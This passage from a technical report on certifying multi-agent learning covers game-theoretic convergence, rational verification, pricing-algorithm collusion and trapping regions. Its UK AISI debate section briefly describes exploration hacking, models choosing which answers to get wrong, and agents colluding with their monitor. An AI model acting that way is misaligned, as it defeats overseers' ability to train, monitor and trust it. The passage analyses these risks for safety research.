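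Training against a live attacker did reduce harmful responses. The 14-billion-parameter model gave them to 37% of the disguised prompts, compared with 51% for a version trained on a fixed set of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, but when both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

However, the results are far from the theorem's conclusion. By the end of training, the defender was winning almost every time against its own attacker, yet 37% to 54% of the disguised prompts still worked on the Qwen models. Any one of those prompts would have been a better move for the attacker, so the pair had not reached equilibrium. X-Teaming's attacks succeeded for a different reason: they use longer conversations, which the theorem doesn't cover because its game ends after one prompt and one response.

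### UK AISI's plan for debate

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants to base safety cases partly on theory of this kind. In May 2025 its alignment team described a sketch for debate, a training game designed so that honest and accurate answers win. A developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough.
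- The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
- Correct answers most of the time are sufficient for safety.

The claim about playing well corresponds to the convergence premise, and the claim about deployment partly overlaps with the recovery premise. The other two claims divide the safety premise into a theorem about the game and a judgement about the use. The theorem would be an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a property holds if training has enough time, good enough human data and a large enough network.

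UK AISI acknowledges it is far from a safety case of this kind. One obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. Another is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training never reinforces them. The team also writes, "We need some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria." Standard learning theory provides such a reason only for convex problems, and neural network training is non-convex.

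Even a very low error rate might not be enough if a system can choose which questions to get wrong. Users can often tolerate one wrong answer in 1,000 when the errors are random, but a system that chooses its errors might give the wrong answer about whether its successor is safe to release.

Debate and red-teaming also depend on the two sides really competing. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research priorities, includes the question of how to stop AI agents from colluding with the system that monitors them.

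### Checking a property in every Nash equilibrium

Rational verification applies to games with any number of agents, whose goals may conflict only in part. Ordinary model checking checks whether a program can ever violate a property, while rational verification considers only the behaviour that could result from a Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) expresses properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), with symbols such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". "G not-collision" means that no collision ever happens, and "GF cross" means that crossings keep happening forever.

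The two main decision problems are whether the property holds in at least one Nash equilibrium (E-Nash) and whether it holds in all of them (A-Nash). A positive answer to E-Nash may be enough for a designer who can tell the agents which equilibrium to play, but an assessor who cannot predict which equilibrium learning will reach needs a positive answer to A-Nash.

For example, two delivery robots share a one-lane bridge. In each round, each robot enters or waits. A robot that enters alone crosses, but if both enter, they collide and back off. Each robot's goal is "GF cross", and the safety property is "G not-collision".

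Taking turns is a Nash equilibrium without collisions, so the answer to E-Nash is yes. The answer to A-Nash is no, because colliding in the first round and taking turns from then on is also a Nash equilibrium. Both robots would still cross again and again, so neither could gain by acting differently.

Adding "G not-collision" to each robot's goal does not rule out equilibria in which the robots collide. Suppose both robots enter in every round. A robot that changes its strategy alone either waits forever or collides, and it misses its goal in both cases. Neither robot can gain by changing alone, so colliding in every round is a Nash equilibrium. A barrier that admits one robot at a time would prevent collisions in every equilibrium.

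If a game has no Nash equilibrium, every property passes the A-Nash check, because there is no equilibrium in which it could fail. This can happen because strategies in this framework are deterministic, and some games have no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies. An assessor should therefore check first that an equilibrium exists.

When both the goals and the property are written in LTL, E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Gutierrez and colleagues reduced the computation by restricting the goals and properties. One restricted form, GR(1), covers statements such as "if cars keep arriving, the light keeps turning green". In another case, each agent maximises its long-run average reward, which resembles what reinforcement learners do.

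| Agents' goals | Property | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete (needs only polynomial memory) |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Average reward | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Average reward | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The robots' original goals have the GR(1) form and "G not-collision" is an LTL property, so their game belongs in the second row. The software tool EVE, described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can perform such checks. Its inputs are a model of the system, the agents' LTL goals and a claim about the equilibria. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, extends the theory to games with random transitions, which a model of real traffic would need.

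All the cases in the table assume that every agent sees the full state. When agents have only partial information, rational verification is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can answer every case. Each of the four traffic lights reads only its own road sensors, so a supplier would have to simplify the model or find a special case that an algorithm can handle.

A Nash equilibrium also rules out gains only for an agent that changes its behaviour alone, but two lights from the same supplier could change together. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) studies the strong secure equilibrium, which covers such groups. In this equilibrium, no coalition can make an outsider worse off without also making one of its own members worse off. An agent may still gain in ways that harm nobody else, so a strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose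 one of three traders who regularly exchange goods helps another to cheat the third, and the victim stops trading with both. The helper has lost a partner and gained nothing, so it has no reason to help. For a standard class of games, deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs exists is PSPACE-complete.

Any result from rational verification applies to a learning system only if learning leads to a Nash equilibrium. Gradient learners can settle on a stable point that is not a Nash equilibrium, as the first section showed, so a positive answer to A-Nash does not cover that point.

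### Stable mixed equilibria and collective rationality

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) connects the stability of an equilibrium with how well the agents do there. It examines which mixed equilibria remain stable when nobody knows exactly how the agents learn.

So and Ma model an agent's learning rule as a positive-definite matrix applied to the gradient of its reward, which covers every small change that improves the agent's own reward. Let H be the block-diagonal matrix built from the agents' matrices, and let J be the Jacobian from the eigenvalue test. They call an equilibrium uniformly stable if, for every such H, all eigenvalues of H⁻¹J have zero real part.

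The condition requires the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J to have zero rather than negative real parts because agents here adjust their action probabilities directly. An agent's own probabilities do not affect the slope of its own reward, so the diagonal blocks of J are zero and its eigenvalues add up to zero. If one eigenvalue had a negative real part, another would have a positive one, and learning would move away from the equilibrium.

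By the theorem, if all joint policies near a mixed equilibrium pass this test, none of them would make every agent better off. The proof is short for two agents whose policies are each a single number. Let x₁ and x₂ be their distances from equilibrium, with signs. Ignoring the parts of each agent's reward that it cannot influence, the rewards are a·x₁x₂ and b·x₁x₂ for some constants a and b. The eigenvalues of J are ±√(ab), and their real parts are zero only if ab is zero or negative. In that case, a and b do not have the same sign, so any move that benefits one agent either harms the other or leaves its reward unchanged.

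Matching pennies passes the test, since J has eigenvalues ±4i at the equilibrium p = q = ½. If the rules change so that both agents win a point when the coins match and both lose one when they differ, the eigenvalues at that equilibrium become ±4, and it is unstable. Learning that moves away from it improves the outcome for both agents, because they average 0 there and earn 1 each when they agree on a side.

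So and Ma also prove that agents that explore to some extent converge to a point near a uniformly stable equilibrium if they start close enough and learn slowly enough. This makes the result relevant to real learners, but it supports only a limited safety claim. The result concerns the agents' own rewards, so it does not protect anyone outside the game. It also leaves out harm that an agent suffers regardless of its own actions, such as exhaust fumes drifting over from the next junction. It does not apply to strict equilibria.

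Stability at a strict equilibrium can leave everyone worse off. *The Invisible Hand of Stability* (2026), a set of seminar slides, gives an example in which several agents send jobs to a shared computer. When they send just enough jobs to keep it busy, each agent can gain a little by sending more, so learning moves away from this efficient point. Eventually the computer spends most of its time switching between jobs. An agent that then sends fewer jobs does worse, so this wasteful state is stable.

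### Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Pricing algorithms provide the best-documented evidence that stable behaviour can be unsafe. In the main simulation study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), two Q-learning agents each sold one product. In every round, each agent saw both prices from the previous round, chose one of 15 prices and received its own profit as its reward. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

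With a production cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and two sellers acting as a monopoly would charge about 1.92. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning parameters. They counted a session as converged when neither agent's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds. In a typical case, convergence took about 850,000 rounds on average. By then the agents were earning 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition, so each earned about 44% more than under competition. The share of the extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

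One agent was then forced to cut its price for a single round. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, and both prices climbed back to their old level within about five to seven rounds. The high price was therefore a stable physical equilibrium when the policies were fixed. The same response made price cuts unprofitable, so the agents' ability to recover from a disturbance kept customers paying too much.

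Several economists have questioned how far this applies to real markets. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in 2022 that Q-learning is too slow to be a practical threat, and that high prices in a simulation do not prove that the algorithms have learned to collude. At one price change a day, 850,000 rounds would take more than 2,300 years, although a seller could do most of the training in simulation.

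John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that agents that learned only from the price they charged ended up with prices well above the competitive level, while agents that also worked out what the other prices they could have charged would have earned ended up at or near it. A certificate for a pricing agent therefore has to specify the learning rule as well as the market.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and three co-authors studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Their 2020 working paper found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when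 both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit algorithms that slowly learn to avoid competition. But the researchers could not see the algorithms, so they could not confirm how the margins rose.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that agents based on GPT-4 did so within 300 rounds of a similar pricing game. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the agents adapted by reading the price history and their own notes. Small differences in the prompt changed the prices, which were lower when the prompt included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A certificate for such agents would have to cover the exact wording of the prompt, even if the provider has frozen the model.

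In all these studies, the sellers did well by their own reward functions, which do not count the harm to customers. An assessor of pricing agents therefore needs a limit set outside the game, such as a learned price at most 5% above the competitive price.

### When several equilibria are stable

A game can have both safe and harmful stable equilibria, in which case the starting point determines which one the agents reach. *The Invisible Hand of Stability* illustrates this with traffic signals. "Green means go" and "red means go" are equally stable conventions. If drivers instead ignore the signals and go with the same low probability whatever the color, that is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because a slight preference for going on green soon turns into a rule.

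Suppose two fleets of self-driving cars learn these conventions from scratch. Let p and q be the probabilities that each fleet treats green as "go". Both fleets earn 1 when they agree and lose 1 when they disagree, as in the modified version of matching pennies. Under gradient learning, p + q − 1 keeps its sign and grows in size until the probabilities reach their limits. The fleets therefore settle on "green means go" if p + q starts above 1 and on "red means go" if it starts below 1. For example, starting values of 0.55 and 0.47 lead to "green means go", but lowering the first value to 0.52 leads to "red means go".

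Both conventions work among the cars, but suppose pedestrians have learned to cross when the cars have a red light. "Red means go" is then a stable equilibrium in which cars kill pedestrians. The supplier could exclude it by starting both fleets' probabilities at 0.9, well inside the basin of attraction of the safe convention. The certificate would have to include those starting values and the largest disturbance it covers, because a faulty software update that reduced both probabilities to 0.4 would send the fleets to the unsafe equilibrium.

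## Proving that learning settles on a stable equilibrium

The convergence and recovery premises both need a proof about the learning process. No single proof works for every game, so a supplier has to find one that fits, in four steps:

1. Identify the class of game from the agents' reward functions.
2. Fix the learning rule, including its step size, its exploration rate and what each agent observes.
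3. Check the condition under which that rule converges in that class of game, with a margin for errors in the measured rewards.
4. State whether the result is global (it holds from every starting policy) or local (it holds only from policies near the equilibrium).

The statement must also make clear that the agents' actual policies converge, because many published theorems concern only averages over time. A typical theorem covers agents with vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run no single fixed action would have earned them more per round. It shows that their average behaviour approaches a "coarse correlated equilibrium". Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that do worse than some alternative no matter what the other agents do.

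### Potential, monotone and zero-sum games

A potential game has a single function Φ that changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. If each agent follows the gradient of its own reward, the agents together perform gradient ascent on Φ. With small enough steps, Φ never falls, so the agents cannot cycle. If Φ also has an upper limit, its gradient eventually approaches zero.

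When rewards are smooth and each agent's policy is a single number, a game has a potential if the Jacobian J is symmetric everywhere, meaning that agent 2's policy affects agent 1's slope exactly as much as agent 1's policy affects agent 2's. The four traffic lights would probably fail this test, because a long green light upstream can lengthen the queue downstream without a matching effect in the other direction. The supplier could create a potential game by giving all four lights the same reward, equal to the negative of the total waiting time at all the junctions. Each light would then need data from the other three, which the model certificate's line on channels forbids.

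Learning in a potential game converges from any starting point, but not always to the same equilibrium. The two fleets of self-driving cars that learn what a green light means share one reward, so theirs is a potential game, but they can still settle on "red means go".

In a monotone game, moving the joint policy in some direction never strengthens the agents' push in that direction. If F collects the slopes of the agents' own rewards, the condition is

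(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0 for all joint policies x and y,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The game is strongly monotone if the left-hand side is at most −α|x − y|² for some positive number α. The proof of convergence is then short. Let y be an equilibrium x* where all slopes are zero. In continuous time the squared distance V = |x − x*|² changes at the rate 2F(x) · (x − x*), which is at most −2αV. V is therefore a Lyapunov function that shrinks exponentially from any starting point. There can be only one such equilibrium, since two would have to lie at distance zero from each other. With separate updates the same argument works for step sizes below 2α/L², where L is the fastest rate at which F changes with the joint policy.

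To check strong monotonicity, an engineer computes the eigenvalues of ½(J + Jᵀ), the symmetric part of the Jacobian, and confirms that all are at most −α at every joint policy. A system can fail this test and still be stable. In the two-agent example whose stable equilibrium is not Nash, the symmetric part has an eigenvalue of about +1.24, yet learning converges from every starting point.

Two-player zero-sum games are a borderline case. In matching pennies, the left-hand side of the condition is zero for every x and y because the contributions from the two agents' slopes cancel. The game is therefore monotone but not strongly monotone, which is why gradient learners in continuous time circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A little exploration stops the circling. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) uses a general result that Q-learning dynamics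 converge to the unique QRE of any monotone game at any positive exploration rates. The result extends to networks of agents in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

### Strict equilibria under regularised learning

Most games with several agents belong to none of these classes. In such games, a supplier can look for a particular equilibrium that learning converges to when it starts nearby. The candidates are known exactly for regularised learning, a large family of rules in which agents follow their accumulated rewards subject to a penalty, as in the earlier study of cycling. Unlike a Q-learning agent, a regularised learner never discounts old rewards, so the totals keep growing and the penalty matters less and less.

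Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) prove in *Survival of the strictest* that in generic finite games, a Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable under these rules if and only if it is strict. "Stable" here means that, for any confidence level below 100%, agents that start close enough to the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it with at least that probability. Full certainty is impossible because an unlucky series of observations can drive the agents away permanently.

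The theorem covers agents that learn after each round what every action would have earned, as a driver can with a navigation app. It also covers agents that see only the reward of the action they took. These agents estimate the action's reward by dividing what they earned by the probability of choosing that action. If an agent took an action with probability 0.2 and earned 1, it records 5 for that action and 0 for the others. These estimates are correct on average but noisy, so the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace for the effect of the noise to fade. One common schedule shrinks the learning rate roughly as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of rounds, so the step after 1,000 rounds is about a hundredth of the first. A certificate for agents that learn at a constant rate cannot rely on this proof.

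Strictness matters because at a strict equilibrium every agent puts all its probability on one action, and that action remains the best one when the others deviate slightly. The rewards therefore push agents back towards the equilibrium from anywhere nearby. Giannou and colleagues use this push to build a Lyapunov function. Noise can make the function rise at individual steps, but they show that with high probability the accumulated noise never exceeds a fixed limit. When it stays within that limit, agents that start close enough remain in the region where the rewards push them back, and they eventually converge to the equilibrium.

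At a mixed equilibrium, an agent is indifferent between at least two actions, so differences in expected reward do not hold its policy there. The rewards from those actions still differ in individual rounds, and one such difference moves the policy by a definite amount, so the agents cannot stay in a neighbourhood smaller than that step. This part of the proof does not show how far they move after leaving, so it does not rule out certifying a larger region around a mixed equilibrium.

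The theorem does not contradict the earlier example of gradient learning in which a strict Nash equilibrium was unstable, because each agent in that example could choose any real number, rather than probabilities over a finite list of actions. It is also consistent with the stability of the equilibrium in matching pennies under Q-learning, where each agent plays heads or tails with equal probability, because Q-learning agents never stop exploring.

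For a certificate, the theorem's main weakness is that it guarantees a neighbourhood without giving its size. Sometimes the supplier can work out most of it by hand. In the game of the two fleets, "green means go" is each fleet's better choice whenever the other fleet follows it more than half the time, so learning pushes both fleets towards that equilibrium wherever both probabilities exceed ½. How far inside this region the fleets must start depends on the noise, the step sizes and the required confidence. The theorem can't be used for games that have no strict equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

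### Policy gradients in Markov games

The theorem on strict equilibria covers repeated games with a single state. Real traffic has multiple states, and a traffic light's action now affects the queues it faces later. Convergence proofs for Markov games, which include such states, used to cover little more than the zero-sum and potential cases. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues ask which equilibria of an arbitrary Markov game attract policy-gradient learners (*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, 2022).

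In this setting, the agents play one episode with fixed policies, use that episode to estimate the gradients of their expected rewards, and update their policies before the next episode. If every state remains reachable under every policy, any joint policy at which no agent's gradient points to an improvement is a Nash equilibrium. This rules out the flat spots and local optima where gradient learning can get stuck in other settings.

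The paper then ranks equilibria by how strongly the slopes v(π) pull a nearby joint policy π back to the equilibrium π*:

- At a second-order stationary equilibrium, v(π) · (π − π*) ≤ −μ|π − π*|² for some positive μ. This is the inequality for strong monotonicity again, but only near π*.
- At a strict equilibrium, where each agent takes one definite action in each state, v(π) · (π − π*) ≤ −μ|π − π*|.

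With the squared distance, the pull fades as the agents get closer to the equilibrium. They converge with high probability if they start near enough, and the squared distance falls in proportion to 1/√n after n episodes. Getting ten times closer therefore takes about 10,000 times as many episodes. With the plain distance, the pull does not weaken as they approach. With a small change to the update rule, the agents then reach the equilibrium exactly in a finite number of episodes, despite the noise.

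Giannou and colleagues note that it is not easy to construct a game with an equilibrium that satisfies only the weaker inequality, so in practice the theorem mostly applies to strict equilibria. It assumes a finite number of states, a separate probability for each action in each state, and agents that all observe the full state. The traffic lights don't meet the last assumption because they read only their own sensors, and a neural network doesn't meet the second because it shares its parameters across states.

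*Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (Mavroforas and Roosta, 2026) studies games whose dynamics the agents must learn from data. A central computer fits a model of the dynamics, solves a simplified version of the game for an approximate Nash equilibrium, and sends each agent its policy. As the data accumulate, the policies approach approximate Nash behaviour in the real game. Even with this central coordination, the proof assumes that the solver's choice of equilibrium is stable, so that a slightly better model leads to a slightly different equilibrium rather than a jump to another one. In a game with several equilibria, this stability is a large part of what a safety certification would have to prove.

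### Q-learning in network games

Global results are possible outside potential and monotone games if the agents explore enough. Hussain and colleagues (2024) prove one for agents on a network, where each agent plays a two-agent game with every neighbour, uses the same policy in each game, and earns the sum of the rewards. The total number of agents does not appear in the conditions for their result.

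The theorem uses three quantities:

- The influence bound δₖ is the most by which the reward of any one of agent k's actions can change when a single neighbour switches its action.
- The intensity of identical interests σ measures how far two neighbours' rewards rise and fall together. If A is the table of agent k's rewards against agent l, and B the table of agent l's rewards against agent k, then σ is the largest value of ‖A + Bᵀ‖ over all pairs of neighbours. The double bars stand for the operator norm, the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. In zero-sum games A + Bᵀ = 0, so σ = 0.
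- The network norm is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has.

Q-learning dynamics converge from every interior starting point to a unique QRE if every agent's exploration rate Tₖ satisfies either of these conditions:

Tₖ > δₖ × (number of agent k's neighbours)

Tₖ > ½σ × (largest number of neighbours of any agent)

The proof treats exploration as part of the reward. A QRE of the original game is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent also receives T times the entropy of its policy, a bonus for acting unpredictably. The proof then shows that the modified game is strongly monotone by bounding the eigenvalues of its symmetrised Jacobian. The entropy bonus contributes at most −T to every eigenvalue, because its second derivative with respect to a probability p is −T/p and p is at most 1. Each interaction between two neighbours contributes a block of size at most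 ½σ, and together the blocks add at most ½σ times the largest number of neighbours any agent has. If T exceeds this total, every eigenvalue is negative and the modified game is strongly monotone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions, then gives a Lyapunov function.

The printed proof for the condition with δ has a gap when influence bounds differ between agents, because it applies a rule that holds only for symmetric matrices to a non-symmetric one. An assessor can avoid the problem by using the largest δ in the network for every agent.

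The condition with δ also applies to games that do not split into pairs, so a supplier could try it on the traffic lights. Suppose a change in one neighbour's setting can alter a light's nightly reward by up to 600 vehicle-seconds. With two neighbours, T would have to exceed 1,200 vehicle-seconds. A setting that saves 100 vehicle-seconds would then be only about 9% more likely to be chosen than one that saves nothing, since exp(100/1,200) ≈ 1.09. The lights would converge, but to nearly random choices among the permitted settings.

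The bound on ε expresses the same cost. At a QRE, Hussain and colleagues find

ε = the largest value over all agents of T × (ln p_max + H),

where p_max is the probability of the agent's most likely action and H is the entropy of its policy. In the worst case this is 0.28T for an agent with two actions, 1.10T for ten and 2.63T for a hundred. A supplier therefore wants T as low as the condition allows, and the shape of the network largely determines how low that is. For 15 agents that play a variant of rock–paper–scissors known as the Shapley game, for which σ = 2, the thresholds are:

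| Network | Largest number of neighbours | T must exceed | With the sharper norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star (one hub, 14 others) | 14 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The last column uses a third condition from the paper, for networks where all pairs play the same game. This condition replaces the largest number of neighbours with the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere.

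Simulations of the discrete algorithm followed the same pattern. In ring networks, adding agents did not change the exploration rate needed for convergence. In fully connected networks, the rate rose in proportion to the number of agents. In a nearly zero-sum game with σ of at most 0.05, the required rate was far lower than in the Shapley game.

The paper also proposes a way to get closer to a Nash equilibrium. A central controller starts with exploration rates that satisfy the theorem, lowers the rate of whichever agent determines ε, and stops when learning no longer converges. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this generally reduced how much agents could gain by deviating. But the final rates can lie below the proven threshold, and the controller checks for convergence using only the last 500 updates, so certifying the final policies would require separate evidence.

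### Random networks

The links between agents may also change from day to day, for instance when robots can communicate only within a certain range. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, therefore assume that each pair of N agents has a link with probability p, independently of the other pairs. All linked pairs play the same game. Their basic condition is T > σρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. With probability at least 1 − η, this eigenvalue is no larger than

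(N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/η)) + ⅔ ln(2N/η).

The first term is the expected number of neighbours, and it dominates in large networks with a fixed p. If T exceeds σ times the whole expression, learning converges to a unique QRE from any interior starting point, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the network. The main theorem as printed omits the factor σ, but σ is necessary for the argument.

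With 200 agents, p = 0.05 and η = 0.05, each agent has about ten neighbours on average, while the expression comes to 29. The expression is larger because it has to allow for not knowing which agents are linked. Once the links are fixed, an assessor can compute the eigenvalue directly and will usually find a lower threshold. The basic condition is also twice as strict as the corresponding one from 2024. The extra factor of two appears to come from a loose step in the proof, since a standard bound on block matrices gives ½σρ.

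Leonte and colleagues simulated the discrete update with 50 runs per setting. In one game, learning on sparse networks (link probability p = 0.05) converged at exploration rates below 2 even with more than 150 agents, whereas at p = 0.75 it could fail with 25. A related theorem covers networks made of communities, with different link probabilities inside and between them. In a certificate, a cap on links can therefore replace a cap on the number of agents, and an operator can enforce it by limiting the robots' radio range.

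These are all sufficient conditions, so learning may converge even when they fail. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) instead derives a necessary condition by averaging over randomly drawn competitive games. Learning in these games can become chaotic even when they are close to zero-sum. The resulting stability boundary is exact only as the number of actions approaches infinity. A designer can use it to identify types of system in which learning may not converge, but not to certify a particular game.

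### A ring where the certified outcome is the less safe one

Suppose four delivery robots work at the corners of a rectangle, and each shares a corridor with each of its two neighbours. In every round, each robot keeps left or right and earns 1 for every neighbour that makes the same choice. Two neighbours that choose differently meet head-on, which is the harm to be avoided.

When one neighbour switches sides, the reward of an action changes by 1, so δ = 1. With two neighbours, the first condition requires T > 2. Both reward tables are the identity matrix, so their sum has norm 2 and σ = 2. The second condition therefore also requires T > ½ × 2 × 2 = 2.

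A direct calculation gives a lower threshold. Let m be the probability that a robot keeps left minus the probability that it keeps right. Keeping left then earns m₁ + m₂ more than keeping right, where m₁ and m₂ belong to the two neighbours. The QRE formula becomes

m = tanh((m₁ + m₂)/2T),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that satisfies tanh(z) < z for every positive z. Let M be the largest absolute value of m among the robots. Then M ≤ tanh(M/T), and for T ≥ 1 this is possible only if M = 0. So for every T above 1 the only equilibrium is the one where each robot tosses a coin. Learning also converges to it, because the game has a potential that still works after adding the entropy bonus.

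Below T = 1, the coin toss becomes unstable and two stable equilibria appear, one with all robots mostly on the left and the other with all robots mostly on the right.

| Exploration rate T | Probability of the common choice | Neighbouring pairs that meet head-on | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 50% | No |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 36% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 4% | No |

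The theorem certifies convergence only where half of all pairs conflict. At T = 0.5, about 4% of pairs conflict, but the game has two stable outcomes, so the global guarantee fails. Closeness to a Nash equilibrium, measured by ε, is also misleading. At the coin-toss equilibrium, ε = 0 because a robot whose neighbours choose at random cannot do better by changing. At the matched equilibrium with T = 0.5, ε is about 0.04 because the robots still explore. An assessor who looked only at uniqueness, global convergence and ε would prefer the coin-toss equilibrium on all three, despite its higher conflict rate.

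A local proof gives a better certificate. Suppose T = 0.5 and every robot starts by keeping left more than half the time. Consider the robot with the lowest m. Its neighbours' m is at least as high, so keeping left earns it at least 2m more than keeping right. While m is below its equilibrium value of 0.958, this advantage outweighs the effect of exploration, which pushes the robot towards a 50:50 choice, so the lowest m rises. Likewise, the highest m falls if it is above 0.958. All robots therefore converge to keeping left 97.9% of the time. The certificate has to include the starting condition, which the supplier can satisfy by starting every robot with a 90% probability of keeping left.

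Without that condition, longer rings can settle in worse patterns. With eight robots and T = 0.3, one stable equilibrium has three neighbouring robots on the left and three on the right. The two robots at the boundaries between these groups each choose left or right with equal probability. About 27% of pairs then meet head-on, even though the robots explore less than before.

### What the proofs assume and practice lacks

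The theorems on Q-learning apply to learning in continuous time, but software learns in discrete updates. In matching pennies, continuous-time learning converges at any positive T. The discrete algorithm replaces a fraction α of each action's old score with the latest reward, and near the equilibrium it converges only if α is below 2T²/(1 + T²). At T = 0.1 that limit is about 0.02, so with α = 0.05 the agents spiral away from the equilibrium, even though it is stable in continuous time. A certificate should therefore state α and include a check of the discrete update.

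The model also gives each agent the exact expected reward of every action, including those it did not take. A real agent sees one noisy reward at a time. With a constant α, its policy keeps fluctuating around the QRE, so a supplier has to bound the fluctuations and compare that bound with the radius within which the safety tests hold.

The network games have only one state. Hussain et al. and Leonte et al. both leave games with several states to future work. A supplier could treat each night's choice of traffic-light settings as one round of a one-state game, but only if the queues clear overnight, so that one day's traffic does not affect the next day's rewards.

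The exploration rate has to stay above the threshold for as long as learning continues. Developers often reduce exploration once a system is in service, since random actions cost money. If the operator of the four robots lowered T from 2.1 to 0.5 while they were still learning, the certified equilibrium would become unstable, and the robots would move to one side or the other. The certificate would then no longer describe the system, even though the change would reduce collisions in this game.

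## Bounding learning that never settles

The line on learning in the model certificate for the four traffic lights requires only that every setting stay between 24 and 36 seconds, so lights whose settings cycled within that range forever would meet it. Czechowski and Oliehoek developed a method for this weaker kind of claim, in which the supplier names a set of joint policies and proves that learning never leaves it. Such a proof would also suit the EU AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance. But the assessor still has to test all 28,561 joint settings in the set.

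### Trapping regions

A trapping region for the learning rate γ is a closed and bounded set T of joint policies from which every update leads strictly inside T:

x + γF(x) lies in the interior of T for every x in T.

Learning that starts in T therefore never leaves it. If T is convex, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that T also contains a learning equilibrium, but learning need not approach that equilibrium.

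For small learning rates, checking the boundary of T is enough, because a process that moves in small steps must come close to the boundary before crossing it. If F is continuous and points inwards everywhere on the boundary, it also points inwards in a thin layer just inside, and steps shorter than the layer's thickness cannot jump across it.

The check is simplest when T is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, because its boundary then has two flat faces per parameter. Fᵢ must be positive wherever parameter i is at its lower limit and negative wherever it is at its upper limit. For example, if the limits are 20 and 40 seconds, learning must lengthen a 20-second green and shorten a 40-second one, whatever permitted settings the other three lights have.

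This condition suits systems with several owners. Each supplier can check the two faces of its own light if it knows how the other lights affect its rewards and which limits they stay within. If a controller enforces those limits on another town's lights, their learning rule does not matter.

How small the steps must be depends on the Lipschitz constant L, a number such that F changes by at most L times the distance between two points. Let m be the weakest inward push on any face and M the largest push anywhere in the box. The push still points inwards at any distance below m/L from a face, and no update moves a parameter by more than γM. The box is therefore a trapping region if

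γ < m/(LM).

### Two agents that circle an equilibrium

In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 chooses a number ψ to reduce the loss ψ⁴ + εψθ, and agent 2 chooses θ to reduce θ⁴ − εψθ. The small positive number ε sets how strongly they affect each other. Under gradient learning,

F₁ = −4ψ³ − εθ and F₂ = −4θ³ + εψ.

The only equilibrium, (0, 0), is also a Nash equilibrium, but the agents move away from it when they are close. Near zero the cubic terms are negligible, and each update multiplies the squared distance from zero by about 1 + γ²ε². (The printed proof has 1 + εγ, which is too large but still implies growth.) Farther out, the cubic terms pull the agents back, so they end up circling. They circle because the step size is fixed. In continuous time, ψ² + θ² would fall at the rate 8(ψ⁴ + θ⁴), and the agents would converge.

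A square around zero with half-width r has its right face at ψ = r, where F₁ equals −4r³ − εθ. The inward push is weakest at the corner θ = −r, where it is 4r³ − εr. This is positive if r > √ε/2, and by symmetry the other three faces give the same condition. Czechowski and Oliehoek prove the result for r = √ε, a square twice as wide as necessary.

### Proof by subdividing the faces

Corners settle the matter here because the push changes steadily along each face. For other learning rules with a known formula, the paper gives an algorithm that checks each face as follows:

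1. Evaluate Fᵢ at the centre of the face. If it is zero or points outwards, reject the box.
2. If it points inwards by more than L times half the face's diameter, accept the face, since the push cannot change sign before the edge.
3. Otherwise cut the face in half along its longest side and apply the same tests to both halves.

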